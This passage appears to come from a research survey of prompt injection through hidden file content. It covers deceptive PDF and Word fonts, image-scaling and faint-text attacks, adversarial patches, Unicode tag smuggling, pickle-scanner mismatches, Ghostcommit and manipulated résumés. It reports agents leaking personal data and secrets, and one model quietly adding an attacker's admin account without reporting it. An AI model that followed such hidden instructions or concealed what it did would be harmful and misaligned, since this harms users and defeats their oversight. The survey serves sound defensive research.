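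Models from one company may have similar habits, so comparing the same model across different services is more informative. GPT-5.4 was exposed to 21 gaps through OpenAI's API but only 17 through Microsoft's Azure cloud service. Gemini 3 had 12 gaps through the API and none in web chat, where its behaviour on short documents was consistent with reading images of the pages. Sonnet 4.6 had 15 gaps through both Amazon's Bedrock service and Anthropic's own API.

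A change between OpenAI's versions supports the same conclusion. GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 were both exposed to 21 gaps, and GPT-5.5 to 18. The three that disappeared all involved text hidden by its size or position, and Azure had blocked the same three for GPT-5.4. A new rule in the ingestion software is the simpler explanation, because a model that had become better at spotting deception would probably not have improved on only those three.

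Liu and Ming could observe the conversion directly in Ollama and LM Studio, which run models on a user's own computer, by looking at the text each application passed to its model. That text already contained the wrong reading for 16 gaps in Ollama and 17 in LM Studio. Running a model locally keeps a document off other people's servers but doesn't make the extraction more faithful. Two of the replaced-text gaps affected neither application because their extractors ignored replacement text.

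Extracted text differs consistently enough between PDF tools to identify which tool produced it. Each of the 16 tools gave a distinct combination of outputs for a four-page test document. An auditor or an attacker could use such a document to infer how an AI service probably reads PDFs. In a commercial service, the result can only suggest a type of extractor, because the company may clean up the text or combine several tools. Kimi's web chat once displayed a record of its work that named one PDF library, but its answer did not match what that library would have returned.

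The model also matters. If the API calls in these tests included page images, as Anthropic's and OpenAI's documentation suggests, those companies' models received the correct text and still often reported the false text. But the ingestion software determines whether the false text reaches the model at all, which is why Liu and Ming say that exposure depends "mainly" on it.

Liu and Ming planted false statements rather than instructions, so their results do not measure how often a model would obey a hidden instruction to send an email or delete a file. They left that question to other research, though the same gaps could be used to hide such instructions. They reported their findings to all seven companies before submitting the paper.

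### Fonts that display one word and store another

In *PDF Mirage*, published years before people uploaded files to chatbots, Markwood, Shen and colleagues (2017) altered fonts so that a PDF displayed one text while its stored characters spelled another. They called this content masking and tested it on three kinds of online service that relied on text extracted from PDFs rather than the rendered pages.

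One target was the software that assigns papers to reviewers at academic conferences. It compares the words in a submission with the words in each reviewer's publications. Markwood and colleagues rebuilt the system used by INFOCOM, a large networking conference, using 114 reviewers and 2,094 of their papers. An author could steer a paper to a chosen reviewer by masking some words, and the reviewer would see nothing odd on the page. Two dishonest colleagues could use this to review each other's work.

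Markwood and colleagues also targeted Turnitin, which checks for plagiarism by comparing students' work with existing texts. If the stored text is gibberish, nothing matches, but a similarity score of zero looks suspicious because even original essays share common phrases with other writing. They therefore masked only part of the text in ten published papers, aiming for scores of 5 to 15%.

Markwood and colleagues also submitted five masked papers to search engines. Bing, Yahoo and DuckDuckGo indexed the papers under their stored text, so a search could lead to a page that showed entirely different text. Google indexed the papers too, but the masking did not work on it. The researchers attributed the wider weakness to services avoiding optical character recognition (OCR), which reads text from an image, because it took too much computing time. Computing time is still a reason to prefer text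 extraction to OCR.

None of those services could act on an instruction. Xiong, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Prompts, Visible Threats*, used deceptive fonts to give language models hidden instructions, so their study partly measures obedience, which Liu and Ming did not measure. In one set of tests, the hidden text told GPT-4o to insert a company slogan or a political message into its answer. With PDFs, GPT-4o did so in 70% of the slogan tests and 63% of the political tests, compared with 47% and 20% with web pages.

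In another set of tests, Xiong and colleagues connected Claude 3.7 Sonnet to a Gmail account and hid text asking it to email an attacker personal details from the conversation. They ran 60 tests for each type of detail. When the hidden text asked directly, the model sent names in 50% of tests but never sent Social Security or credit card numbers. When the text made the request look innocent, the model sent names in 92% of tests and each type of number in 20 to 30%.

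Xiong and colleagues call the phrasing decisive, especially for the most sensitive data, but their regression analysis found a clear effect only for the sensitivity of the information. The models they tested are several generations old, and the attack assumed that the user had already allowed the model to send email without asking again. The percentages are better evidence that a font can pass hidden instructions to a model than of how often a current agent would follow them.

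In a small user study in the same paper, ten volunteers each looked at 20 files with plainly visible injected instructions and 20 with instructions concealed by fonts. They flagged 144 of the 200 visible cases and none of the 200 concealed ones. Xiong and colleagues then gave the unflagged files to GPT-4o, which blocked about a fifth of each type. Overall, the attacks succeeded in 22.5% of the visible cases and 79% of the concealed ones, and nearly all of the difference came from the human check. The comparison does not show whether fonts hide instructions better than, say, very small type.

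Luo, Zhang and Zhong (2026) tested the font attack on six platforms that use multimodal models, planting incorrect text instead of instructions. Most systems that relied on text extraction returned the wrong words, while systems that used OCR read the page correctly. This agrees with Gemini's results in web chat and suggests that reading the page as an image defeats the attack. Luo and colleagues also got past a check on the preprint site arXiv that tries to detect PDFs made with TeX, a typesetting system. The check depended on metadata and fonts, which an author can alter without changing how the paper looks.

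A mismatched font can also show a person text that is hidden from the model. LayerX, a security company, made a web page that showed visitors instructions that, if followed, would have given an attacker control of their computer. AI assistants that examined the page's stored text found only harmless fan fiction about a video game, and every assistant the company tested failed to identify the danger. In Liu and Ming's terms, this is a failure of completeness as well as soundness. A cautious visitor who asked an assistant whether the page was safe could have been worse off than one who didn't ask.

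### The same problem in Word files

Word files can also contain their own fonts, which help keep a contract's page breaks the same on every computer. Tritium's *Noroboto* (2026) describes an agreement that used this feature to display "Maryland" as the state whose law applied, while the stored text contained "Delaware". Tritium, which makes software for lawyers, prepared the agreement with a group called LegalQuants. All of the AI platforms they tested answered "Delaware" when given the Word version, and most made the same mistake with a PDF.

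The change is a single word, but it could determine which state's law governs a dispute. Tritium notes that the same method could change a price. The attack can arise in any format, not only PDF, that lets a file supply both its text and the shapes that represent it.

Tritium also tried making the whole document's stored text meaningless, but this was less effective. The strongest models detected the problem, rendered the pages and used OCR to recover the words. When only part of the text was unreadable, some platforms, particularly cheap ones, missed a term that extended the agreement to a company's successors. With the one-word replacement, the stored text looked normal, so there was no obvious sign that it needed checking.

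Tritium does not say how many platforms it tested or how often it repeated each test, so "all" may mean only a few. Still, these agents had the tools to read the page correctly and used them when the extracted text was clearly broken, but not when it contained a plausible wrong word.

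## Images that a model reads differently from a person

A system that reads a PDF page as an image avoids the false text stored behind the page, but images can mislead a model in other ways. Software may shrink a picture before the model receives it, and the smaller version can show something different. A picture may contain text too faint for a person to notice but clear enough for a model to read. An attacker can also adjust a picture's pixels to steer a model without adding any words.

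Only shrinking the image creates a parser differential in the strict sense, where two programs turn the same file into different pictures. With faint text and wordless patterns, the person and the model receive the same pixels, so making the programs agree would not help.

### How shrinking changes a pattern

To shrink an image, a program replaces many pixels with fewer. Take a row of eight pixels whose brightness runs from 0 for black to 100 for white:

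100, 0, 100, 0, 100, 0, 100, 0

At full size, this is a row of fine stripes. A program could reduce it to four pixels in several ways.

| Method | Result | Appearance |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every second value, starting with the first | 100, 100, 100, 100 | White |
| Keep every second value, starting with the second | 0, 0, 0, 0 | Black |
| Average each pair of neighbours | 50, 50, 50, 50 | Grey |

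Keeping every third value gives 100, 0, 100, which looks like stripes three times as wide as the real ones. When too few samples of a fine pattern produce a false, coarser one, engineers call it aliasing. It is why a finely striped shirt can shimmer on television.

Under the sampling theorem, a program needs more than two samples per repeat to recover a repeating pattern. The stripes above repeat every two pixels, so shrinking the row by any amount leaves too few samples. Averaging avoids the false stripes by blurring fine detail, which also removes the real stripes.

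Some methods for shrinking images ignore most pixels or give them little weight, so a small share of the pixels largely determines the smaller image. By changing those pixels, an attacker can greatly alter the small version while barely altering the large one.

### Image scaling as an attack

Attacks of this kind predate multimodal agents. Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, analysed why they work and how to prevent them, and credited Xiao and others with the original attack. The targets then were computer vision systems, many of which accepted only one image size. The attack exploits the resizing step, so it does not depend on the learning algorithm that follows. Konrad Rieck, one of the researchers, gave the example of manipulated traffic signs entering the training data of a self-driving car.

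Quiring and colleagues identified a few scaling algorithms that withstand image-scaling attacks and developed a way to reconstruct manipulated images, according to BIFOLD's *preventing image scaling attacks on machine learning*. They wrote that their defence stopped every possible variant of the attack. *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* later found that most existing scaling defences fail when an attack also exploits weaknesses in the model. Both claims can be true, because a defence can secure the resizing step without making the model harder to fool.

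In August 2025, Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* applied the idea to assistants that can act. The security firm prepared images that looked harmless at full size but showed readable instructions once a service had shrunk them. The attack worked on six products or ways of reaching them:

- Gemini CLI, Google's tool for using Gemini from a command line
- Gemini's web interface
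- Gemini's API, through a separate command-line program
- Vertex AI Studio, Google's workspace for developers
- Google Assistant on an Android phone
- Genspark, an AI assistant from another company

In the Gemini CLI demonstration, a user uploaded an image and the model received a smaller copy containing an instruction. The tool had no preview, so the user never saw that copy. Vertex AI Studio did show a preview, but it displayed the original image at full resolution. This is arguably worse than no preview because it gives the user a reason to feel safe.

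The harm also depended on how the agent's tools were set up. The researchers had connected Gemini CLI to Zapier, a service that links programs to one another, using the default configuration, which approved every tool call automatically. The instruction in the image could therefore make the agent email data from the user's Google Calendar to the attacker without anyone confirming the step. A confirmation prompt would have given the user a chance to notice that the agent was sending an email in response to a question about a picture.

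Trail of Bits demonstrated the attack but did not measure how often it succeeded. Image libraries implement the same scaling method in slightly different ways, so the researchers first had to work out which method each product used. An image made for one product would not necessarily work on another.

Trail of Bits advises developers to limit the size of uploads instead of shrinking images. The model then receives the same image the user sees, although users have to resize large photographs themselves. If a product has to transform an image, the firm recommends always showing the user the version that the model receives, even in command-line tools. It does not recommend looking for the safest scaling algorithm, because attacks are not limited to the common algorithms. Its strongest recommendation is that text in an image should never be able to start a sensitive tool call without the user's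 explicit confirmation.

A preview helps only if someone looks at it, which a person uploading one photograph may do, but nobody is watching when an agent opens two hundred product pictures overnight. Requiring the two views to match exactly is also too strict here, because almost any resizing changes almost every pixel, and a viewer may itself shrink a picture to fit the window. Liu and Ming's test for PDFs is more useful. Applied to images, it requires that the smaller image neither add nor lose a claim that matters to the task.

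### Text that becomes readable when the image is small

*Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2026) measures how well a related attack works without knowledge of the target's software. The researchers used an image generator to blend instructions into textured scenes, then tested a fixed set of 300 images on four commercial models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3.5-Plus and Gemini 3 Flash).

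The researchers showed each model an image at 512 by 512 pixels and again at 64 by 64, about the size of a large desktop icon. The attack succeeded if the model reported the instruction in the small version but not in the large one. The average success rate was 58.75%, with little variation between models. The best existing image generator the researchers tried for comparison reached 41.08%.

The effect mostly disappeared at larger sizes. The average fell to 17.68% at 128 pixels, 6.85% at 224 and 5.60% at 336. Zhao and colleagues describe the 64-pixel test as a stress test and do not assume that real products shrink images so far. OpenAI's documented reduction from 2,048 pixels to 1,600 is much milder. These results suggest that one image is unlikely to work on every system. They are consistent with the findings on Gemini and Genspark, where the attackers had tailored each image to a known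 scaling method.

Two features of the test make the 58.75% figure hard to apply to agents. The researchers asked each model to describe the image and say what text it could see, which directed it to look for words. They counted a success when the model read the instruction, whether or not it obeyed. They also used the model's answer to judge whether the text was hidden at full size, and they do not claim that a person would miss it.

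The researchers separately tested whether an agent would follow the hidden instruction by placing the images on web pages that the agent had to use. Gemini 3 Flash noticed the instruction in 67.67% of cases, up from 37.33% in the baseline, but took an action the attacker wanted in only 4.00%, up from 2.33%. GPT-4o noticed it in 30.33%, up from 12.67%, and took such an action in 3.67%, up from 1.67%. With 300 cases, harmful actions rose from 7 to 12 for Gemini and from 5 to 11 for GPT-4o. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. Zhao and colleagues say they found some influence on agents but not reliable hijacking.

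Aliasing probably isn't the main cause of this effect. The picture works more like a mosaic, in which a person sees separate tiles up close and a face from across the room. Shrinking the picture blurs the fine texture that obscured the words, whereas in aliasing the fine detail produces a false pattern. The defence tests also suggest that aliasing isn't the main cause. Careful averaging, a standard remedy for aliasing, left the success rate at 67%, compared with 68% without it. Blurring, compression and random masking made no real difference either.

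The researchers' consistency check, ScaleGuard, worked better. It compares the full-size image with nine smaller versions and rejects the image if text appears consistently in the small versions but not in the large one. Quiring, Müller and Rieck had already shown in *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (2023) that a program can reliably detect older scaling attacks that change the whole reduced image, even when the attacker knows about the detector.

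| Test of ScaleGuard | Attack images | Successful without it | Successful with it | Clean images rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed attack | 70 | 43 (61.4%) | 17 (24.3%) | 0 of 70 |
| Adapted attack | 40 | 17 (42.5%) | 6 (15.0%) | 0 of 40 |

Zhao and colleagues adapted the attack by giving the attacker access to the detector and retraining the image generator on images that had got past it. ScaleGuard then rejected 27.5% of the attack images, down from 40%, but it still blocked most of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. The adapted attack was also weaker to begin with, perhaps because images that avoid the detector tend to be harder for the model to read.

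One round of adaptation is a mild test because a determined attacker would keep adapting. The tests also used an open model and a fairly lenient standard for success. Under a stricter standard, the adapted attack succeeded seven times without ScaleGuard and three times with it, too few to support a firm conclusion. Zero false alarms out of 70 is encouraging but compatible with a true rate of about 4%, which would be a nuisance in an office that handles thousands of images a day. Each check also requires a model to read ten versions of the picture.

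### Faint text that only the model notices

White text on a white page in a PDF is still stored as text, so an extractor can return it. In an image, letters in exactly the background colour leave no trace, because their pixels are identical to those around them. Faint text in an image must therefore differ slightly from the background for a model to read it.

In October 2023, when multimodal chatbots were new, Riley Goodside gave one a white image that looked blank but contained off-white writing. The chatbot followed the writing and mentioned a sale at the cosmetics chain Sephora (Vivian, 2026, *AI 黑魔法（10）*). The result was harmless because the chatbot could only reply.

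Two years later, Chaikin and Sahib's *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* described a similar weakness in Comet, Perplexity's AI browser. Comet lets people take a screenshot of a web page and ask questions about it. If the page contained an image with camouflaged text, that text reached the model with nothing to distinguish it from the user's question and could direct the browser's tools. Chaikin and Sahib work for Brave, which makes a competing browser. They reported the flaw to Perplexity on October 1, 2025, and published it on October 21.

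A browser agent can do particular damage because it acts with the user's logins. Browsers normally stop one website from reading another's data, but that rule doesn't restrain an assistant that is allowed to visit both. Chaikin and Sahib recommend that a browser open websites or read email on the user's behalf only when the user explicitly asks. A question about a screenshot would then not permit the assistant to open the user's inbox.

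In July 2026 the AI security company DeepKeep announced InkJect, an attack that used faint text against models that write code. Davison (2026), in *Visual prompt injection vulnerability bypasses AI guardrails*, describes a test in which a developer asked a model to add a basic information page to a website, using material from a public code repository. An image in the repository contained hidden instructions. The model added the page, but it also added, without reporting it, a member login system with an administrator account that the attacker could use.

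DeepKeep tested two versions of the attack on GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5. One version used nearly invisible text, and the other used text distorted so that OCR software could not read it. *Пустая на вид картинка — полноценная команда для ИИ* (Antipov, 2026) reports that all four models followed commands hidden in both ways, although they would have refused the same commands as ordinary text. DeepKeep also said that success rates varied between the models, so the attack did not necessarily work most of the time. The company sells protection against such attacks, and it told OpenAI and Anthropic about its findings.

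Faint text, which a model reads as a sentence while a person sees a blank page, is a parser differential only if the human eye counts as one of the two parsers. The eye has no grammar that an engineer could compare with the model's, and nobody can replace it with a shared parser, as Android's developers did with their two components. The person and the model also have the same information, since anyone can read faint text by increasing the image's contrast. Looking at a full-size picture, however, doesn't show how it will appear to the model after a particular service shrinks it.

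InkJect involves a real difference between how the security scanner and the model read an image. Some products first run OCR on an image and search the resulting text for commands. When the writing is distorted, the scanner gets nonsense or no text at all, while the model reads it correctly. Ptacek and Newsham found the same problem in network monitors in 1998. Checking the model's own reading of the image would close this gap, but the person would be no more aware of the text than before.

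A preview is a sensible defense against image scaling but does little against faint text, because the user would see the same blank-looking picture again. A transcript of the words the model found would help more.

*Image-based Prompt Injection* (2026) found a clear trade-off between hiding text from people and getting the model to follow it. The paper tested eight instructions that had worked at least 90% of the time under other conditions. In one comparison, they succeeded in 303 of 800 attempts with the largest text and 214 of 800 with the next size down. When the text was blended into the colours of the picture, the success rate never exceeded 10%. Results as strong as DeepKeep's may therefore depend on the model and on a plain background, where there is little to interfere with reading the text.

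Research by Cisco suggests that the trade-off is not fixed. SecurityWeek reports that Cisco's team took images whose text was too degraded for a person to read and made small changes to their pixels, after which models could follow the instructions. A person may notice something in such an image but takes it for visual noise.

### Patches that contain no words

An attacker can also steer a model with an image that contains no text. A model turns an image into numbers and calculates its output from them, so an attacker with a copy of the model can calculate which small changes to the pixels make a chosen output more likely. Bagdasaryan and colleagues showed in 2023 that altered images could steer open chat models. By 2026 the targets included computer-use agents, which look at screenshots and operate a mouse, keyboard or terminal.

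In *AgentHijack*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) placed an optimised patch on a web page that an agent visited during an ordinary task. The patch looked like just another picture on the page, but it was meant to make the agent type a harmful command into a terminal, such as one to copy a private key, change a settings file or stop a service. All the experiments ran on the researchers' own pages and virtual machines.

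They tested five open models on 120 cases each and counted how often the attack reached each of three stages. In the first, the model produces the attacker's command in its output. In the second, the agent's software, which converts the model's text into actions, accepts the command as an action. In the third, the command changes something on the computer.

| Model | Command in the model's output | Accepted as an action | Computer changed |
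|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 89.2% | 66.7% | 55.8% |
| Aguvis-7B | 83.3% | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 70.8% | 43.3% | 14.2% |
| EvoCUA-8B | 79.2% | 50.0% | 6.7% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 100.0% | 25.0% | 0.0% |
| All 600 cases | 84.5% | 47.0% | 20.3% |

Judged by the model's output alone, UI-TARS was the most vulnerable of the five agents, yet the attack never achieved its goal there. UI-TARS tended to click in the wrong place or repeat itself. Other agents produced malformed commands, kept inspecting the page or went back to their original task. Some of the agents were safer mainly because they carried out actions badly, and that protection will not last as agents improve. Liu and colleagues also attribute part of the drop in the attack's success to web rendering, cropping and compression, which slightly altered the patch between training and the live page.

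Qwen3.5-4B, the smallest model, accounts for 67 of the 122 full successes and raises the overall rate to 20.3%. The rate for the other four models is about 11%. A full success could still be hard to spot. In one case, the agent opened a terminal, copied a file for the attacker and then continued installing the program the user had asked for.

The conditions also favoured the attacker. Liu and colleagues trained each patch on the same model they later attacked, which requires access to the model's internal workings. Every harmless task already involved opening a terminal, so the attack only had to change what the agent typed there. The patch's position also mattered. In one comparison, it produced the command in 11 of 12 attempts at its original place on the page but in none of 96 attempts at eight other places nearby, so a different window size might have protected a user by chance.

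A wordless patch is hard to describe as a parser differential, even loosely. Faint text contains a sentence that the model reads correctly and a person may overlook, but a wordless patch contains no sentence at all. No standard defines what its pattern means, so we cannot say that the viewer interpreted it correctly and the model did not.

LangSec's idea of a weird machine is a closer match, since crafted input gives an attacker control over a computation that nobody planned, but it is still imperfect. A program with corrupted memory no longer runs as designed, and a programmer can find and repair the fault. The model performs the same kind of arithmetic on the patch as on an ordinary photograph, so there is no faulty line of code to fix.

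Ding, Xia and colleagues (2026) combined faint text with optimised pixels in *Covert Visual Prompt Injection against Commercial Multimodal Large Language Models*. They overlaid the text on a picture and changed the picture's pixels to make it resemble the attacker's instruction in a model's internal representation. They report that this worked better than earlier methods on several closed models, whose inner workings an attacker cannot inspect. If the results hold for agents, keeping a model's weights private will protect less against such images than the patch experiments might suggest.

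## Metadata, invisible characters and files valid in two formats

Some of a file's content never appears in the ordinary view, unlike faint text in an image, which increasing the contrast can reveal. A photograph's metadata may record where it was taken, a PDF may have another file attached, and a line of text may include invisible characters. Programs have good reasons to read much of this content.

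### Metadata and descriptions

Metadata includes a document's title and author, the program that made it, and the camera settings, time and location stored with a photograph. An agent receives metadata only if the software that prepares the agent's input includes it. OpenAI's image input, for example, omits metadata, so an agent would need another program to read it from a photograph.

PDF software often leaves out metadata too. In OneOffTech's *Ultraviolet*, a document extraction developer reports that most of the parsers they tested ignore it. Other invisible parts of a PDF vary in how likely they are to reach an agent.

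| Content | Ordinary purpose | When an agent may receive it |
|---|---|---|
| Title, author and software | Cataloguing | Rarely, because most parsers ignore it |
| Bookmarks | Moving around a long document | If the developer uses them to find headings |
| Descriptions of figures | Helping people who can't see the figures | If the software reads accessibility tags |
| Attached files | Supplying data to other programs | If the developer asks the parser for them |
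| JavaScript | Mostly filling in forms | Rarely, because most parsers remove it |

Attachments can cause the same invoice problem even when the page contains no misleading text. Some electronic invoices, including those in the German ZUGFeRD format, are PDFs with the bill attached as structured data for accounting software. The format is designed for the software to read the attachment while the clerk reads the page. If the two gave different totals, the company could pay the wrong amount. OneOffTech recommends attachments as an easy way to get clean data but tells developers to treat them as untrusted.

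Comments are harder to classify, because a user can usually display them but may not think to. Forcepoint's researchers found injected instructions in the metadata and code comments of web pages, which browsers do not display, according to trackr.live's *Unicode Tag Smuggling Is Prompt Injection With a Byte Signature*.

Image descriptions, often called alt text, are meant to contain words that sighted readers do not see. A blind person may depend on them to understand a chart, and they may be an agent's only information about a picture if it receives the document as text only. Accessibility tags can also record a page's reading order and the structure of its tables. On one project with very long documents, OneOffTech used bookmarks and tags to find the relevant passages, which made the work about 50% faster and used roughly 70% fewer tokens.

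Discarding all of this would therefore make some documents less accessible and some agents less accurate. But a description can be false. Under Liu and Ming's test, it should not add material claims to those in the picture or contradict them. A person or a model has to look at the picture to check this.

Metadata can also help defenders. OneOffTech suggests using the identifier stored in a PDF to check that the file came from a company's own document system. This works against accidental mix-ups, but an attacker who has seen a genuine file may be able to copy its identifier.

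### Characters that display as nothing

Unicode includes many invisible characters with ordinary uses. Some control how letters join in Persian and several Indian scripts, and others select a version of an emoji. The tag characters, which correspond to the basic English letters, digits and punctuation marks, have caused the most trouble for language models.

Unicode originally provided tag characters to mark the language of a text. It has since deprecated that use, but some emoji still need them, as trackr.live's *Invisible Unicode Tags Smuggle Instructions Past Your LLM Filter* explains. The characters can reach a model because tokenizers keep them as distinct tokens, according to *Reverse CAPTCHA* (2026). *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses* (2026) notes that security researchers have known since 2024 that several leading models read them as ordinary text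 and follow instructions written in them.

The same paper proposes a benign use, in which a teacher adds invisible text to an assignment to help detect students who paste it into a chatbot and hand in the reply. This is still an indirect prompt injection under the definition used here, because the model acts for the teacher instead of the student who is using it.

Software is working properly when it displays nothing for a tag character, or keeps the character because an emoji might need it. But no current use of tag characters requires a model to read them as sentences. LangSec therefore suits them better than it suits faint text in a picture. Valid emoji sequences follow a fixed pattern, so a simple recogniser could accept them and reject all other tag characters.

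The security company FireTail showed how invisible characters could affect an assistant connected to a user's accounts. vict0ni's *ASCII Smuggling in Google Gemini* describes a calendar invitation whose title looks like "Meeting" to the recipient but which Gemini reads differently. Cyber Security News' *ASCII Smuggling Attack Gemini* describes a favourable product review that also contains an invisible advertisement for a scam website. A model that summarises the reviews may recommend the site to shoppers.

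FireTail reported the problem to Google on September 18, 2025. According to BeyondMachines' *Cybersecurity experts warn of ASCII smuggling prompt injection vulnerability*, Google declined to fix it and classed it as social engineering, which means tricking a person rather than breaking software. That classification has some merit where the harm depends on the user believing what Gemini reports, but it makes less sense for an agent that can act without the user. A month earlier, Willison's *The Summer of Johann* had listed Google's coding agent Jules as vulnerable to invisible instructions because it ran on Gemini. Jules also had unrestricted outbound access to the Internet.

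FireTail tested tag characters on several assistants in September 2025. Its *Peek a boo 🫣 emoji smuggling and modern LLMs* (2026) reports tests of a related method, which hides text in an emoji. Five assistants appear in both sets of results.

| Assistant | Tag characters, 2025 | Text hidden in an emoji, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Appeared to remove them | Not vulnerable |
| Claude | Appeared to remove them | Not vulnerable |
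| DeepSeek | Vulnerable | Not vulnerable |
| Gemini | Vulnerable | Vulnerable |
| Grok | Vulnerable | Vulnerable on the second attempt |

Microsoft's Copilot also appeared to remove tag characters. Language Log's *Invisible text via Unicode tag characters* (2024) reports that by August 2024 Microsoft had fixed a flaw that let attackers use these characters to steal data through Microsoft 365 Copilot. DeepSeek did better in 2026, but the second test used different characters, so the result does not show that it fixed the earlier problem. All of these companies have released newer models since the tests, so the table is a poor guide to their current products.

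A developer at OneOffTech put invisible characters and several other kinds of hidden text into one PDF and ran it through ten PDF parsers. Most open-source libraries returned the hidden text. Some cloud services did not, probably because they turned the pages into images and used OCR. A few tools replaced invisible characters with ordinary spaces, which split words. The developer calls these results a starting point because the test used a single file and only some of each parser's settings.

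AWS, Amazon's cloud business, warns that a filter in a Java application can remove one invisible character and leave fragments that combine into another. The filter therefore has to run repeatedly until it finds nothing more to remove.

Logs of an attack may also be misleading. A security analyst reading them may see only a harmless emoji. If the software cleans the text before logging it, the log will not contain the hidden instruction at all, even if the model received it.

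### One file, two formats

A polyglot is a file that is valid in two formats, so two programs can open it and find different content. A container holds several parts, which may be in different formats. A Word file, for example, is a ZIP archive with separate parts for the text, pictures and document properties. An email can contain plain and formatted versions of the same message as well as attachments.

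Polyglots (files valid in two formats) and emails with both a formatted and a plain-text message can be dangerous when one program checks them for another. If a company's scanner treats a polyglot as a picture but the agent's software treats it as a document, the scanner may approve the file without checking the content that reaches the agent. Similarly, the scanner might check an email's formatted message while the agent reads the plain one.

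Little measured evidence exists on how often polyglots mislead agents in this way. Neither Liu and Ming nor Li measured what happens when a scanner and an agent interpret one file as two formats, so we can't infer from their success rates how well a polyglot would work.

### Fourteen disagreements about pickle files

The closest measured parallel is in pickle files, which often hold machine learning models. Pickle has no official specification. Two of Python's three pickle modules load the files, and the third lists their instructions without running them. The public scanners for malicious models rely on the third module, so a scanner and a loader can interpret the same file differently.

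In *PickleFuzzer*, Applegate and Kellas (2026) studied the code of all three modules and wrote a grammar for the format. Their tool used the grammar to generate valid files and gave each file to every module. It looked for cases where only some modules reported an error, or where the two loaders finished with different data in memory.

In a week, the tool generated more than 42 million files that exposed a disagreement, but these came from only 13 distinct discrepancies, all found in the first six minutes. A 12-hour run with larger files added one more.

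Four of the 14 were critical because the scanners' module reported an error on a file that at least one loader would accept. Applegate and Kellas used one of these to make a malicious file that ran commands when loaded but was not flagged by a scanner. Other researchers had already found malicious models on Hugging Face that exploited this kind of mismatch. Another of the four involved null characters, as the PayPal certificate did. Three of the four now have fixes.

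These failures also depended on how the scanner handled errors. A scanner that rejected every file it could not read would have blocked all four routes, but also rejected some harmless files that load normally. This strongly supports LangSec's strictness in a security scanner, where wrongly rejecting a file usually does less damage than letting a malicious one through.

A researcher who examined the same code by hand for about 60 hours also found 14 discrepancies, including four that the tool had missed. One of those four could also help an attacker get past scanners.

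The comparison with agents has limits. All three modules read the same format, so these files are not polyglots. Pickle files can run code as soon as someone loads them, whereas an agent might read a document that a scanner missed and still refuse its instructions. The study is good evidence that scanners and the programs they protect can read the same file differently, but it does not measure how often such a difference would let an attacker control an agent.

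### The PNG that reviewers did not open

*Researchers hid a prompt injection inside a PNG* (Sood, 2026) reported on July 11 that a harmless-looking picture could make AI coding assistants expose sensitive data. According to NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case*, the primary source is a disclosure by Sudipta Chattopadhyay and Murali Ediga of the ASSET Research Group at the University of Missouri-Kansas City. The two researchers called the attack Ghostcommit.

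The instructions were in the picture's pixels, not its metadata. Hyrax (2026) describes them as readable text, so a person could have seen them by opening the image. The attack did not need a file valid in two formats, invisible characters or even the faint text used in InkJect. It worked because neither the people nor the programs checking the change examined the picture.

The attacker submits a pull request (a proposed change to a software project) that adds the picture and a file of coding conventions containing an instruction for agents to consult the picture. Human reviewers often skip images, and the AI review tools exclude them by default. If the project accepts the change, a developer may later ask a coding agent to do a routine task. The agent reads the conventions, opens the picture and follows its instructions to copy the project's passwords and keys into the new code in encoded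 form. Scanners for leaked secrets do not recognise the encoded text, and the attacker can recover the secrets from it once the code is public.

Chattopadhyay and Ediga also examined 6,480 pull requests from 300 of the most active public software projects and found that 73% of the accepted changes had received no substantive review from a person or a bot. If this figure includes changes by developers the projects already trusted, a stranger's change may face more scrutiny.

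Whether the attack worked depended more on the coding tool than on the model. Malwarebytes' *Ghostcommit attack hides malicious AI instructions in images* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet followed the hidden instructions in Cursor and Google's Antigravity but refused in Claude Code. Claude Code refused with every model the researchers tested. Antigravity had one of the lowest failure rates in Li's tests of false information, so an agent that resists misleading facts may still follow an attacker's instructions.

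## Hidden instructions found in real use

Researchers made most of the harmful files described so far, including the document in Bargury's demonstration. These files show what an attacker could do, but not how often anyone tries. Better evidence of that comes from files that people circulated for their own purposes, such as job applications, academic papers, phishing emails and court filings.

Hidden text in one of these files is evidence of an attempt. The attempt succeeds only if the text reaches a model, influences its output and changes the outcome in the sender's favour.

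### Two hundred thousand résumés

The largest count comes from hiring. In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined 196,682 résumés from hireEZ, a recruitment software company. The researchers, from hireEZ, Duke and three other American universities, wrote the paper for the USENIX Security Symposium in August 2026. Of the résumés, 83,277 came from a product that matches applicants to jobs and covered July 2024 to November 2025. The other 113,405 came from employers' applicant tracking systems and went back to July 2019.

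The team built two detectors. The first flags text that is tiny, close to the background colour or almost absent from the rendered page, then uses GPT-5 to judge whether each flagged passage is a deliberate manipulation. The second uses GPT-5 to compare images of the pages with the extracted text and identify what appears only in the extracted text. This is almost a direct test of Liu and Ming's soundness condition, but it costs 134 times as much per résumé as the first.

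Both detectors processed 62,029 résumés from the newer collection, and the researchers checked some of the results by hand.

| Flagged by | Résumés | Checked by hand | Confirmed as manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both detectors | 517 | 100 | 100 |
| First detector only | 276 | 100 | 60 |
| Second detector only | 85 | 85 | 41 |
| Neither | 61,151 | 100 | 0 |

Many of the first detector's false alarms were decorations or remnants of watermarks. The second sometimes reported that plainly visible text was hidden.

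The researchers used the cheaper first detector for the full count, and it flagged 2,030 résumés, or 1.03%. They estimated that 86% of its flags were correct, which would leave about 1,750 résumés, or 0.9%. They call their figure a conservative lower bound because the detector misses some cases, but its false alarms also inflate the count. They found nothing in 100 unflagged résumés, but the detector could still have missed up to about 3% of the unflagged group. That would be some 1,800 résumés, about twice as many as the two detectors flagged. It is fair to say that the method found about 1%, though "at least 1%" is slightly too strong.

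### What applicants hid

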